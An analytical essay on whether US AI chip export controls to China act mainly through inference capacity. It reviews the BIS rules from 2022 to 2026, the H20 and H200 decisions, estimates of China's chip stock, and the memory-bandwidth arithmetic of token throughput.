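# Judging whether AI chip export controls act mainly through inference capacity and AI deployment

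## The claim and what is needed to judge it

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the advanced chips used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI), but Chinese companies have continued to release strong models. Many analysts of chip policy explain this by arguing that a chip shortage does little to stop a country from building one good model, but does much more to limit what it can do with its models afterward. The shortage limits how many people the country can serve, how long its models can reason over a problem, how many research ideas it can try, and how many AI agents it can keep running. This explanation is the deployment argument. If it is right, a Chinese model that matches an American one on a test is weak evidence that the controls have failed.

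### Training, inference and the controls

Chips supply compute, the computing power available for AI work. A country's compute depends on the number and quality of its chips and on how fully their owners use them. Developers use some of it for training, which sets a model's internal numbers (its weights) by running the model over data or practice tasks. Most of the rest goes to inference, which is running a trained model to produce output, and to experiments, which are trial runs that researchers use to find out what to train next. A company serves its model when it provides inference to users through an app or a paid programming interface (API).

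Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Many companies charge by the token, which *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains as a way to bill for the compute used in each answer. Running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it did, perhaps only a few dozen by that paper's estimate. But a developer trains a model only once, while the number of chips needed to serve it grows with the number of users. In January 2025, Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang wrote in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* that AI companies typically use 60–80% of their compute for deployment.

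Training and inference also differ in what limits a chip's speed. In training, the limit is usually arithmetic. In inference, a model can process all the tokens of a user's question at once, but it has to write the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip rereads from memory the model's weights and the KV cache, a stored record of the earlier tokens that grows with the text. On long texts, the chip spends much of its time waiting for this data, so memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip can read its memory) limits the speed of the answer more than arithmetic does.

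The US rules have mostly restricted chips based on their arithmetic performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An exporter needs a licence to sell China a chip above the thresholds, and for the most powerful chips BIS starts from a presumption of refusal.

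The controls have changed several times. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, responded to the 2022 rule with the H800, which performed much like the restricted H100 for the Chinese developer DeepSeek's work, according to Heim and Huang. The US restricted the H800 in October 2023. Nvidia then offered the H20, which was weaker for training but strong for inference. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and reversed itself in July, a sequence that David Feith criticised in testimony in June 2026. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to sell China the more powerful H200 and its equivalents case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the latest change, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters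 now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China. Before this change, Chinese developers could rent access abroad to chips they were not allowed to import.

### The deployment argument

Heim, who led research on compute at RAND, a US policy research organisation, set out the argument in April 2025 in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. He predicted that Chinese models would probably catch up with American ones within the year, but held that this would not decide the competition. He compared compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it cannot make many units, and each costs more than it would for a rival with ten factories, which spreads its fixed costs over a much larger volume and has lines to spare for new products. Similarly,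 a country short of chips can gather enough to train a competitive model, since even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. But it lacks the capacity to deploy that model widely, support many developers at the frontier, or try many approaches.

RAND republished the article as *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), with a chart showing US compute capacity at 77% and Chinese capacity at 12%, presumably of the world total. Those figures cover all uses, including research, training and deployment. The ratio between them is a little over six to one, although Heim puts it at roughly ten to one in the text.

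As an illustration, treat the shares as 77 units of compute for the United States and 12 for China, and suppose that one frontier model takes 4 units, including preparation. Both countries can train one, which leaves the United States 73 units for everything else and China 8, a ratio of about nine to one. China's shortage then affects its other uses of compute. If a frontier model instead takes 15 units, China cannot build it at all, and the shortage appears in training first. The deployment argument therefore depends on a frontier training run being small relative to the national stock of chips. It also depends on countries choosing to put the frontier model ahead of other uses, which nothing obliges them to do.

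The ratio can also change with US policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis, compares the chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. It projects that the ratio will peak at seven to one in 2027 if Washington takes a deal-making approach to Beijing, but will reach twelve to one that year if Washington enforces strict controls.

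### Four claims in one

No single piece of evidence can confirm or refute a claim about "deployment", because the term covers too much. Heim's argument contains at least four claims, and one could be true while another is false.

The claim about serving is that Chinese companies cannot supply as much inference as users want at the going price. If so, they should be rationing it by capping sign-ups, slowing service at busy hours, charging more or turning away foreign customers. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* relies on this claim in arguing that more imported chips would let Chinese companies serve users around the world. Reliable service at low prices while usage climbs would be evidence against the claim, unless the models were running on somebody else's chips. That can easily happen with open-weight models, because anyone with enough chips can run the published weights.

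A model can also use more compute on a single answer, by reasoning at length before it replies or by attempting the problem many times. The cost of this test-time compute is sometimes comparable to that of a small training run, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). A developer short of chips might therefore get worse answers from a model as good as its rival's, because it has to cut the reasoning short. This makes it harder to separate having a capability from deploying it. Evidence of the effect would be a gap between the two models that is narrow when both answer briefly and wide when each uses as much compute as its developer can supply.

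Experiments are harder to see from outside. Researchers need compute for trial runs, for generating synthetic training data and for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. Heim and Huang pointed out that R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025, needed a good deal of such work, and that the training cost DeepSeek reported covered only a final pre-training run. Much of this work is itself inference, so the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), separates inference for outside customers from inference inside the laboratory. He expects very different effects depending on which grows. If developers use inference to make the next model, a shortage of inference chips slows training too.

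Agents are models that work through a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code environment. An agent uses inference for as long as it runs, so the number a country can run at once depends directly on its stock of chips. Heim expressed this as a count of virtual employees and estimated that the United States could field about ten times as many as China. But a limit on the number of agents harms a country only when demand comes near it. If Chinese businesses want few agents, the limit has done them little harm so far, and this claim is largely a forecast.

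Chips move between all these uses, which complicates every test. In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, the policy writer Anton Leicht reconstructs the best case for selling China the H20 and notes that an H20 that takes over the serving of customers can free a smuggled training chip for training. A developer's managers also partly decide where a shortage appears, because they can move chips from serving to training the next model, or protect their customers and leave research short.

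### The rival view

In an older view, the controls are meant to keep China from carrying out very large training runs, and their main effect is to delay Chinese frontier models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes the controls this way and notes that this view assumes scaling up training is still the key input to more capable models.

Barath Harithas put this view in a testable form in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He asks whether China can gather enough chips in one place for at least one laboratory to match the American leaders, rather than comparing national totals, and he judged that it could. He projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million, at a time when the largest American training runs used about 100,000.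 He expected the controls to have a marked effect later, when a single frontier run needed millions of chips, which he thought would happen by 2030 if the trend held.

If the rival view is right, the gap between the best Chinese and the best American model should widen as training runs grow, and Chinese developers should shrink or skip the largest runs. They should still have enough chips to serve customers, since chips too weak or too scattered for a big training run can run finished models. If Heim is right, the best models should stay fairly close, and the gaps should appear in usage, price, speed and the number of developers at the frontier.

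Real events often fit more than one explanation. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reported in late November that the newest US curbs would probably slow Chinese model development, and that Tencent and Alibaba had warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. The rival view predicts slower development, but a shortage of experiment compute would also cause it. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the developers lacked chips for the final training run or for the work before it.

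Heim and Harithas disagree less than they seem to. Heim expected the controls to "bite harder" on training too if clusters kept growing. He estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, along with more energy and engineering. In the invented example above, they differ over how many of China's 12 units the flagship takes, how fast that share is growing, and whether the remaining units matter much.

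### One premise, two conclusions

Analysts who agree that AI is shifting from training towards inference disagree about how the shift affects the controls. Heim argues that the controls are effective at limiting China's total compute, so the shortage hurts China more as the need for inference grows. In *Ban the H20* (2025), Venkat Somala, a former staff member of the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that the controls at the time barely restricted inference and that the shift therefore favoured China.

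Somala argued that the controls restricted arithmetic performance, while inference on long texts depends on memory. By his figures, chips typically use about 10% of their arithmetic capacity when generating tokens, against 30–50% in training. A chip with modest arithmetic performance and good memory, such as the H20, can therefore do well at generating tokens. The H20 had 96 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.4 terabytes per second for the restricted H100, and the H20's peak token output was 20% higher. Older chips stay useful for the same reason. Arithmetic performance has grown about threefold every two years and memory bandwidth only about 1.6-fold, so a chip one generation old might still deliver 60–70% of the inference of a current one. China had large stocks of older chips, many of them in scattered clusters that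 were poor for training a large model but adequate for serving one. Somala also credited Chinese developers with a large lead in efficiency.

*The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, counted pending orders from three Chinese firms for over 1.3 million H20s, enough to more than double China's stock of the chip.

Somala and Heim disagree partly because they wrote at different times. Somala was writing while Nvidia could still ship the H20. Heim's article appeared on 29 April 2025, after the administration had blocked those shipments, and lists the earlier sales among Washington's failures. The two hardly differ on the chip itself, since Heim and Huang had already called it highly capable for deployment. They also agree on the remedy, as RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), which Heim co-wrote, called it vital to restrict chips like the H20.

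The remaining disagreement is about quantity, and neither article settles it. Somala gives good reason to think that each Chinese chip is closer to its American counterparts in inference than its arithmetic rating suggests. But China could still have too few chips, and American companies own more chips with fast memory. If Heim's ratio rests on arithmetic alone, it probably overstates the gap in inference, by an amount that depends on the mix of chips, the length of the texts and the quality of the software. Neither Somala nor Heim estimates how much inference China wants, which matters because a country with a sixth of the compute but only a tenth of the demand would not have a shortage.

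### The order of the steps

To judge the deployment argument one has to take the questions in order, because most of the answers depend on earlier ones.

1. Fix the aim. Leicht holds that the controls began with a narrow purpose, to hinder frontier development, and that holding down China's total compute would be a different policy with the wider Chinese economy as its target. A shortage in serving is a success under the broad aim and at most a side effect under the narrow one.
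2. Estimate supply. This means counting the chips in China and those that Chinese firms rent abroad, converting them into tokens, and allowing for gains in efficiency. The answer can change with a licensing decision. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calculated that sales of the H200 up to the permitted maximum of 890,000 would raise China's total processing power by over 250% relative to its projected 2026 baseline, and its inference capacity by more.
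3. Estimate demand, which grows with the number of users and also with the compute that each task takes as reasoning gets longer and agents do more of the work.
4. Read the signs: outages, usage caps, prices, token volumes. They are ambiguous without the two estimates. Heim and Huang noted that surges in usage had disrupted service even at companies with more compute than DeepSeek.
5. Work out the consequences. A developer that is short of chips has to decide whether customers or researchers go without, and the number of agents it can run follows from what is left.
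6. Attribute the cause. US controls are one reason why Chinese firms might lack chips. Beijing has also discouraged them from buying American ones, and demand for AI chips is high everywhere. Only the part of the shortage that would disappear if Washington lifted the controls is an effect of the controls.

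## What the US rules say they are meant to limit

Whether chip controls succeed depends on their aim, and people who argue about them often supply an aim of their own. The official texts are a firmer starting point, as long as one separates the reason for restricting chips from the technical test for choosing which chips to restrict. BIS has usually justified the controls by what China might do with AI, which includes running models as well as building them. For most of the period, though, its tests selected chips that are good for training.

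### The rules of 2022 and 2023

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a change of approach three weeks before the first rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational ones such as advanced logic and memory chips. He added that the sanctions on Russia had shown export controls could harm an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces. The aim is broad, since a very large lead in chips would constrain almost everything China does with AI. But Sullivan discussed chips as a technology, alongside biotechnology and clean energy, and did not say which uses of AI he wanted to slow.

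The October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), rests on narrower grounds. Officials justified it as a response to China's "military modernization", including weapons of mass destruction, and to human rights abuses. They wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and track its citizens with AI tools that process huge amounts of data.

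Several of the uses listed in the background section of that rule involve inference, although the section does not distinguish inference from training. For example, a camera network that tracks people through a city runs a trained model repeatedly. The aim therefore included limiting deployment by the army, the intelligence services and the police from the beginning. Officials did not name ordinary commercial use of AI in China as a target.

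A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS warned twice that China wanted advanced chips for the "development and deployment" of AI models with military value, but it explained the new technical thresholds in terms of training. It had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered nearly the same training capability as the controlled ones, and it described the revision as a way "to ensure ICs [integrated circuits, or chips] for AI training are controlled." It also invited comments on how to treat chips that raised no concern about training large systems.

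This mismatch probably reflects the state of AI at the time more than a deliberate decision not to restrict inference. IFP, which wanted tighter controls, conceded that BIS had written the rules when inference played only a small part in frontier development.

### How the H20 stayed legal

The mismatch also allowed a chip like the H20. Under the 2022 rule, BIS controlled a chip only if it combined high arithmetic performance with links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Fast links matter most when thousands of chips work together to train one model. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links but kept the arithmetic performance.

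In October 2023 BIS closed that route by dropping the test for links, a change the law firm Baker McKenzie highlighted in its summary. The new test used TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added density so that buyers could not get around the rule by combining many smaller chips. A data-centre chip that met any of four conditions then needed a licence or, in the lower tier, at least advance notice to BIS.

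The H20 met none of them. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, and its area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of about 2.9.

| TPP | Performance density | Why the H20 escaped |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | TPP too low |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | density too low |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | TPP too low, by 32 |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | density too low |

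None of the four conditions covers memory, so Nvidia could cut the H20's arithmetic speed to less than a sixth of the H100's and still sell China a chip that was strong at inference. Exporters needed no licence for it unless they knew it was meant for a prohibited use, such as in a supercomputer.

### Memory, clusters and model weights

US officials were mentioning inference by December 2024. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that chipmakers mount beside the processor in an AI chip. BIS called HBM "critical to both AI training and inference at scale" in its press release, but in the accompanying rule it described HBM more generally as important for advanced computing (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

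In a February 2025 RAND commentary, Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim attributed the HBM controls to the importance of memory bandwidth for deployment. That may be correct, but the same package covered chipmaking equipment and software, which suggests that its more direct target was China's ability to make its own AI chips. BIS also left an obvious gap, since a Chinese company could no longer import the memory by itself but could still import an H20 with the memory attached. Lin and Heim warned that this gap undermined "U.S. efforts to limit China's AI deployment capabilities", although officials had not stated that aim so plainly.

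The Biden administration's last major rule focused on training again. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, aimed to regulate the worldwide spread of the most advanced models and of "large clusters" of chips. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS gave many countries an allocation of chips, refused in principle to let any go to arms-embargoed countries such as China, and wanted to keep the clusters "necessary to train" top models in low-risk places. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) describes a companion rule from the same month as also concerning chips "sufficient to train advanced AI models".

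The Diffusion Rule also introduced the first control on model weights. Officials wanted to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from people who might use them for weapons or cyberattacks. The control applied only to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and BIS exempted any that were weaker than the best open-weight model. Nobody can run a model without its weights, so the control could limit deployment of the models it covered, but a Chinese company with enough chips could still serve any model whose weights were public.

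The rule hardly had time to affect anyone, because the Trump administration withdrew it on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) also promised guidance on the consequences of letting US chips be used for "training and inference of Chinese AI models". On its face, this is the clearest official statement that the US government had begun to care about inference.

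The *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) covered only chips "used to train AI models", a phrase from its title. It defined training in a footnote and did not mention inference. Even for training, a company needed a licence only if it knew that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A data centre that ran a Chinese chatbot for the public fell outside the statement. The claim that US policy turned to inference in May 2025 rests on one phrase in a press release.

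### The H20 blocked and released

By then the government had already acted against the H20, on different grounds. In the spring of 2025 IFP urged BIS to stop the pending Chinese orders under the 2022 ban on supplying Chinese supercomputers. IFP calculated that the buyers could comply only by spreading 1.3 million chips over about 500 data centres, with fewer than 2,700 in each. AI chips are much more useful when they are together, so this would be an odd way to use them. IFP also thought Tencent had probably already broken the limit when it trained a large model, Hunyuan-Large, on H20s.

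For the longer term, IFP proposed two ways for BIS to change the test for which chips are controlled. BIS could restrict any data-centre AI chip packaged with HBM of a kind already controlled when sold separately. This would be simple because thresholds for the memory already existed. Or BIS could add memory bandwidth as a third measure alongside TPP and performance density, which officials could adjust as chips changed. IFP's case for either change was mostly about frontier development. It pointed out that developers now rely on inference to make their next models, especially for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through practice at tasks. On that reasoning, limiting inference chips serves the existing aim of slowing Chinese frontier models, so the controls would not need a new aim concerning the Chinese economy.

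On 15 April 2025 Nvidia told investors that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or its links to other chips. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. A Commerce Department spokesman spoke more generally of protecting national and economic security. The US was now using memory bandwidth as a licensing criterion, as IFP had proposed, but it did so through a letter to one company and with a justification that went back to weapons design. Officials may have had inference in mind when they chose memory as a criterion, but they did not give it as the reason.

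The administration gave different kinds of reasons for the July reversal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a television interview that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the United States wanted Chinese developers to keep relying on American technology. He also tied the decision to a trade agreement over rare-earth magnets. In August President Trump called the chip obsolete and said that Nvidia would give the US government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Lutnick's ranking is fair for arithmetic performance but much less so for generating tokens. If the administration adopted a policy in April of limiting Chinese inference, by July it had either dropped that policy or decided that other things mattered more.

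### Leicht's case for selling it

After the reversal, Leicht complained that the administration had said little of substance about its strategy, and he set out the best argument it could have made. He argues that a country with only H20s could not build a competitive frontier model, although he grants that the chip helps improve existing ones. In his account, US policy had until then aimed only at the frontier. He quotes Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, who said in Beijing in 2024 that Washington was not interested in "containing or holding back China". Since China's AI strategy depends on spreading AI through every industry, which takes a lot of inference, a ban on the H20 would signal to Beijing that its whole economy had become the target.

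Leicht suggests that Beijing might respond to that message by sabotaging American projects, setting up a state-run AI programme, cutting off more rare materials or moving sooner against Taiwan. A US government that believed it was winning would have little reason to provoke any of this. It might also welcome continued Chinese purchases from Nvidia, because they would delay China in developing its chips, software and models as one system. Leicht expects Chinese factories to meet domestic demand eventually, so the sales would matter for a few years at most.

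He does not fully endorse this case. The objection he takes most seriously is that each H20 sold to China could free a Huawei chip for sale abroad, where it would compete with the American products the administration wants the world to buy. Another objection is that China could rent H20s in foreign data centres instead. He likes that idea but doubts it would reassure Beijing, since Washington could switch the service off.

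The official texts support about half of Leicht's history. Neither the 2022 rule nor the 2023 revision names Chinese growth as a target, and in both years officials said they wanted to avoid needless harm to trade or American industry. But the rules were never aimed only at frontier models. The uses that concerned officials in 2022 included military planning software and mass surveillance, and an H20 can run both. An exporter also can't easily tell who will use a chip once a large cloud company owns it. BIS made a similar point about chipmaking equipment in 2022, writing that China's fusion of military and civilian industry made restricted uses harder to identify. Officials could therefore have restricted an inference chip for the original reasons. Most of the harm would still have fallen on Chinese businesses, and Beijing might well have read the restriction as Leicht predicts.

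### The H200

Leicht's argument does not extend to the H200. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. BIS implemented this in January 2026 by moving to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters must show that American buyers will still have enough chips, have the chips tested by an independent laboratory in the United States, and limit shipments of a product to China to half the volume sold to American customers.

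The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold BIS set in 2023 to control chips for AI training. Its memory is also faster than the H20's. A government would hesitate to sell it to China whether it wanted to slow Chinese frontier models or limit Chinese deployment. Trump's stated reasons for allowing the sale were American jobs, keeping the American lead in AI, and national security. IFP had proposed a memory bandwidth threshold that would restrict the H20. BIS eventually added memory bandwidth to its published rules, but as a ceiling below which chips can be considered for approval, and both the H20 and the H200 fall below it.

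The limit on volume is arguably the more important change. Earlier rules restricted the quality of each chip China could buy. In January 2026 BIS began to limit how many good chips China could have, whether or not Beijing would let its companies buy them. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips is similar because, according to Morrison Foerster, it applies to data centres that supply significant compute to Chinese companies. Such limits apply to both training and inference.

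### Did the aim change?

Much of the commentary clearly shifted toward inference. Within a few months of the first reasoning models, Lin and Heim were asking for controls on chips "optimized for deployment workloads", and IFP wanted a rule written for inference chips. Officials' position changed less, and not in one direction. They had included the military and police use of AI from the start, they mentioned inference in two press releases, and they restricted the H20 for three months before changing course. They did not publicly justify any of these decisions as a way to limit how widely Chinese companies could serve models or run agents. The technical test changed more, from arithmetic performance and links between chips, to arithmetic performance and performance density, and then to memory and total volume.

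Official texts are imperfect evidence of motive. US export law calls for reasons of national security and foreign policy, and an official who wanted to hold back the Chinese economy would have had good diplomatic reasons not to write that down. Sullivan's speech is consistent with such a wish. But a suspicion about private motives is a weak basis for judging a public rule, and the H20 exports are evidence against it. Exporters could ship the chip without a licence until April 2025, by which time China had about a million of them, according to IFP. A government quietly trying to deprive China of inference capacity would be unlikely to have allowed those exports for so long.

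People can easily credit a rule with an aim they adopted only after seeing its effects. If Chinese companies were short of inference capacity in 2026, that would not show that the 2022 rule had worked as intended, because the US government did not state that aim and wrote a test that let a good inference chip through. Critics make the same mistake when they count a popular Chinese chatbot as a failure of the rule, since nobody had promised to prevent one. A shortage of inference capacity may still be a real effect of the controls, and a government may decide in hindsight that it is a valuable one. But judging whether the 2022 rule achieved its original aims would require evidence about Chinese weapons laboratories, military planners and surveillance agencies, and queues at a consumer chatbot are poor evidence about any of those.

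## Converting China's chips into tokens

The number of tokens China can serve depends on how many chips it has, how fast each chip runs a model and how much of the day each one is busy. Estimates of the number of chips vary widely, mostly because of smuggling. Speed is easier to estimate because it depends largely on a chip's specifications and because DeepSeek once published a full day of figures from its servers.

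### The chips inside China

Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. The *AI Chip Owners* database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks compute, divides each chip's peak 8-bit arithmetic speed by that of an Nvidia H100. A million chips half as fast as an H100 count as 500,000 H100-equivalents.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, counts China's stock of AI chips by source up to about the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a later and higher figure for smuggled chips.

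| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Largest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.5 million H20s, counted as 224,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 1.25 million Huawei Ascends, counted as 701,000 |
| Smuggled (ChinaTalk) | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Nvidia H100s, H200s and B200s |
| Smuggled (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | the same, with more B200s |

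The total inside China is about 1.8 million H100-equivalents with ChinaTalk's smuggling figure and 2.0 million with Epoch AI's. These totals exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The two sources agree well but are not independent. ChinaTalk took many of its import and Huawei figures from Epoch AI, and both smuggling estimates build on a 2024 model from the Center for a New American Security. As an outside check, a reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the speaker meant 16-bit arithmetic, that equals about 1.6 million H100s.

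The number of smuggled chips is the least certain figure. Epoch AI's median estimate was 530,000 when based on reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and 700,000 when based on the number of grey-market sellers in China and their likely sales. The reported cases add up to about 280,000, and allegations about two companies' shipments make up nine-tenths of that. The rest depends on how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch AI allowed for a detection rate from 10% to 80%. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of one indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro.

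Estimates of Huawei's output have also risen sharply. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations after Trump approved the H200, McGuire reported that the Commerce Department had expected China to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025. His central case for Huawei was 400,000, and his aggressive case was 800,000. In its 2026 study of Huawei, Epoch AI estimates that the company actually made 800,000. Foreign parts explain much of the higher-than-expected output. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of such parts during 2026.

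It estimates 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei alone would then increase the stock inside China by nearly half in one year. Nvidia's H200 could add more, but Tom's Hardware reported that shipments to China had stalled even after Nvidia received American licences.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts China's share of the number of chips higher, at about 18%. The two shares differ because China relies more on weaker chips. With a world total of 20 to 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the American share would be 14 to 16 million, or roughly eight times the stock inside China. The gap in new supply is wider. Epoch AI expects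 Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, about 25 times Huawei's output.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

All of these totals measure arithmetic, which limits only part of inference. In prefill, the chip processes the prompt, and in decode, it generates the answer. The chip spends most of its time in decode waiting for memory, but not in prefill, because there it applies each weight it fetches to thousands of prompt tokens at once.

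The H100 and H200 have the same processor, so each counts as one H100-equivalent, but the H200 has more and faster memory. IFP attributes the H200's better inference performance to that memory.

A simple formula gives the highest speed a chip can reach. Suppose it handles B requests together. Each step produces one new token per request, or B tokens in all. To take that step the chip has to read W bytes of weights, which all the requests share, and K bytes of KV cache for each request. If its memory bandwidth is M bytes per second, the reading takes at least (W + B×K)/M seconds. Arithmetic sets a separate ceiling. Each token needs about 2N operations, one multiplication and one addition for each of the N active parameters (the weights the model uses for that token). A chip that performs F operations per second therefore cannot produce more than F/(2N) tokens per second. The lower of the two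 ceilings applies:

tokens per second ≤ the smaller of B×M/(W + B×K) and F/(2N)

Processing more requests together raises the limit that memory bandwidth sets on throughput, because each read of the weights serves all of them. The gain shrinks as the requests' combined caches grow larger than the weights, and it stops when the caches fill the chip's memory. In prefill, arithmetic speed usually limits throughput instead.

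A hypothetical model with 30 billion parameters, all active and stored in one byte each, has a W of 30 gigabytes. If each request has a one-gigabyte cache and the chip handles 40 requests together, the chip reads 70 gigabytes at every step. The two Huawei chips in the table are versions of the Ascend 950, the company's main design for 2026. The figures are upper limits that no real system reaches.

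| Chip | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Prompt tokens read per second | Output tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 4.0 | 296 | 4,900 | 2,290 |
| Nvidia H100 | 3.35 | 1,979 | 33,000 | 1,910 |
| Ascend 950DT | 4.0 | 1,000 | 16,700 | 2,290 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1.6 | 1,000 | 16,700 | 910 |

The H20 generates tokens about 20% faster than the H100, the same margin Somala gave, but it processes prompts nearly seven times slower. With this model, the H20 therefore does more useful work overall only if users send fewer than about half as many new prompt tokens as they get back. Requests to summarise a long document are well above that ratio.

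Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT have the same processor but different memory. Epoch AI thinks Huawei designed the 950PR for processing prompts because it was short of high-bandwidth memory. The 950PR probably uses a slower, more plentiful kind. The scarce memory went to the 950DT, which is designed for generating answers and due in the last quarter of 2026. A company with both can run each phase on the chip that suits it. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 750,000 of the 950PR but only about 320,000 of the 950DT, and the rest are older 910Cs.

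Comparing two chips by arithmetic alone can rank them in the wrong order. Tom's Hardware reported an estimate that the 950PR has 2.8 times the H20's performance, but warned that nobody can verify it because the H20 does not support the 4-bit arithmetic involved. But the H20 should be about two and a half times as fast as the 950PR when writing answers, because its memory is faster.

The H20 also loses its advantage when caches are small. If each cache in the example shrinks to a quarter of a gigabyte, the H20 reaches its arithmetic ceiling of 4,900 tokens per second at about 54 requests. The H100 can handle 200 requests before its memory is full, at which point it produces 8,400 tokens per second. DeepSeek's models keep their caches small with a method called latent attention. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) finds that this method involves more than a hundred times as much arithmetic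 per byte as the conventional one, which pushes decode towards an arithmetic limit. The formula leaves out this extra arithmetic, so it overstates how fast an H20 can run a DeepSeek model.

DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, divided into many "experts", and uses only 37 billion for any one token. N in the formula is therefore 37 billion, but W can be much larger because different requests use different experts. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out that a large batch may need nearly all 671 billion parameters, so a company needs a great many simultaneous users before such a model becomes cheap to run.

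### A day on DeepSeek's servers

*DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reproduces DeepSeek's figures for serving V3 and R1 from noon on 27 February 2025 to noon on 28 February. DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each, or 1,814 chips. The chips processed 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens, or 428 million tokens per chip per day.

DeepSeek also reported average speeds of about 73,700 input tokens per second for a server processing prompts and 14,800 output tokens per second for a server generating answers. At those speeds, the day's input would occupy 95 servers around the clock and the output 131, a total of 226. The figures are therefore consistent with one another, though DeepSeek may have calculated the speeds from the totals.

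The headline figure of 430 million tokens per chip is high partly because DeepSeek had already stored the results of earlier processing for 342 billion of the input tokens and only had to look them up. Excluding those tokens, each chip processed about 239 million, of which 93 million were output. A forecaster who multiplies a number of chips by 430 million assumes that users will repeat themselves as much as DeepSeek's did.

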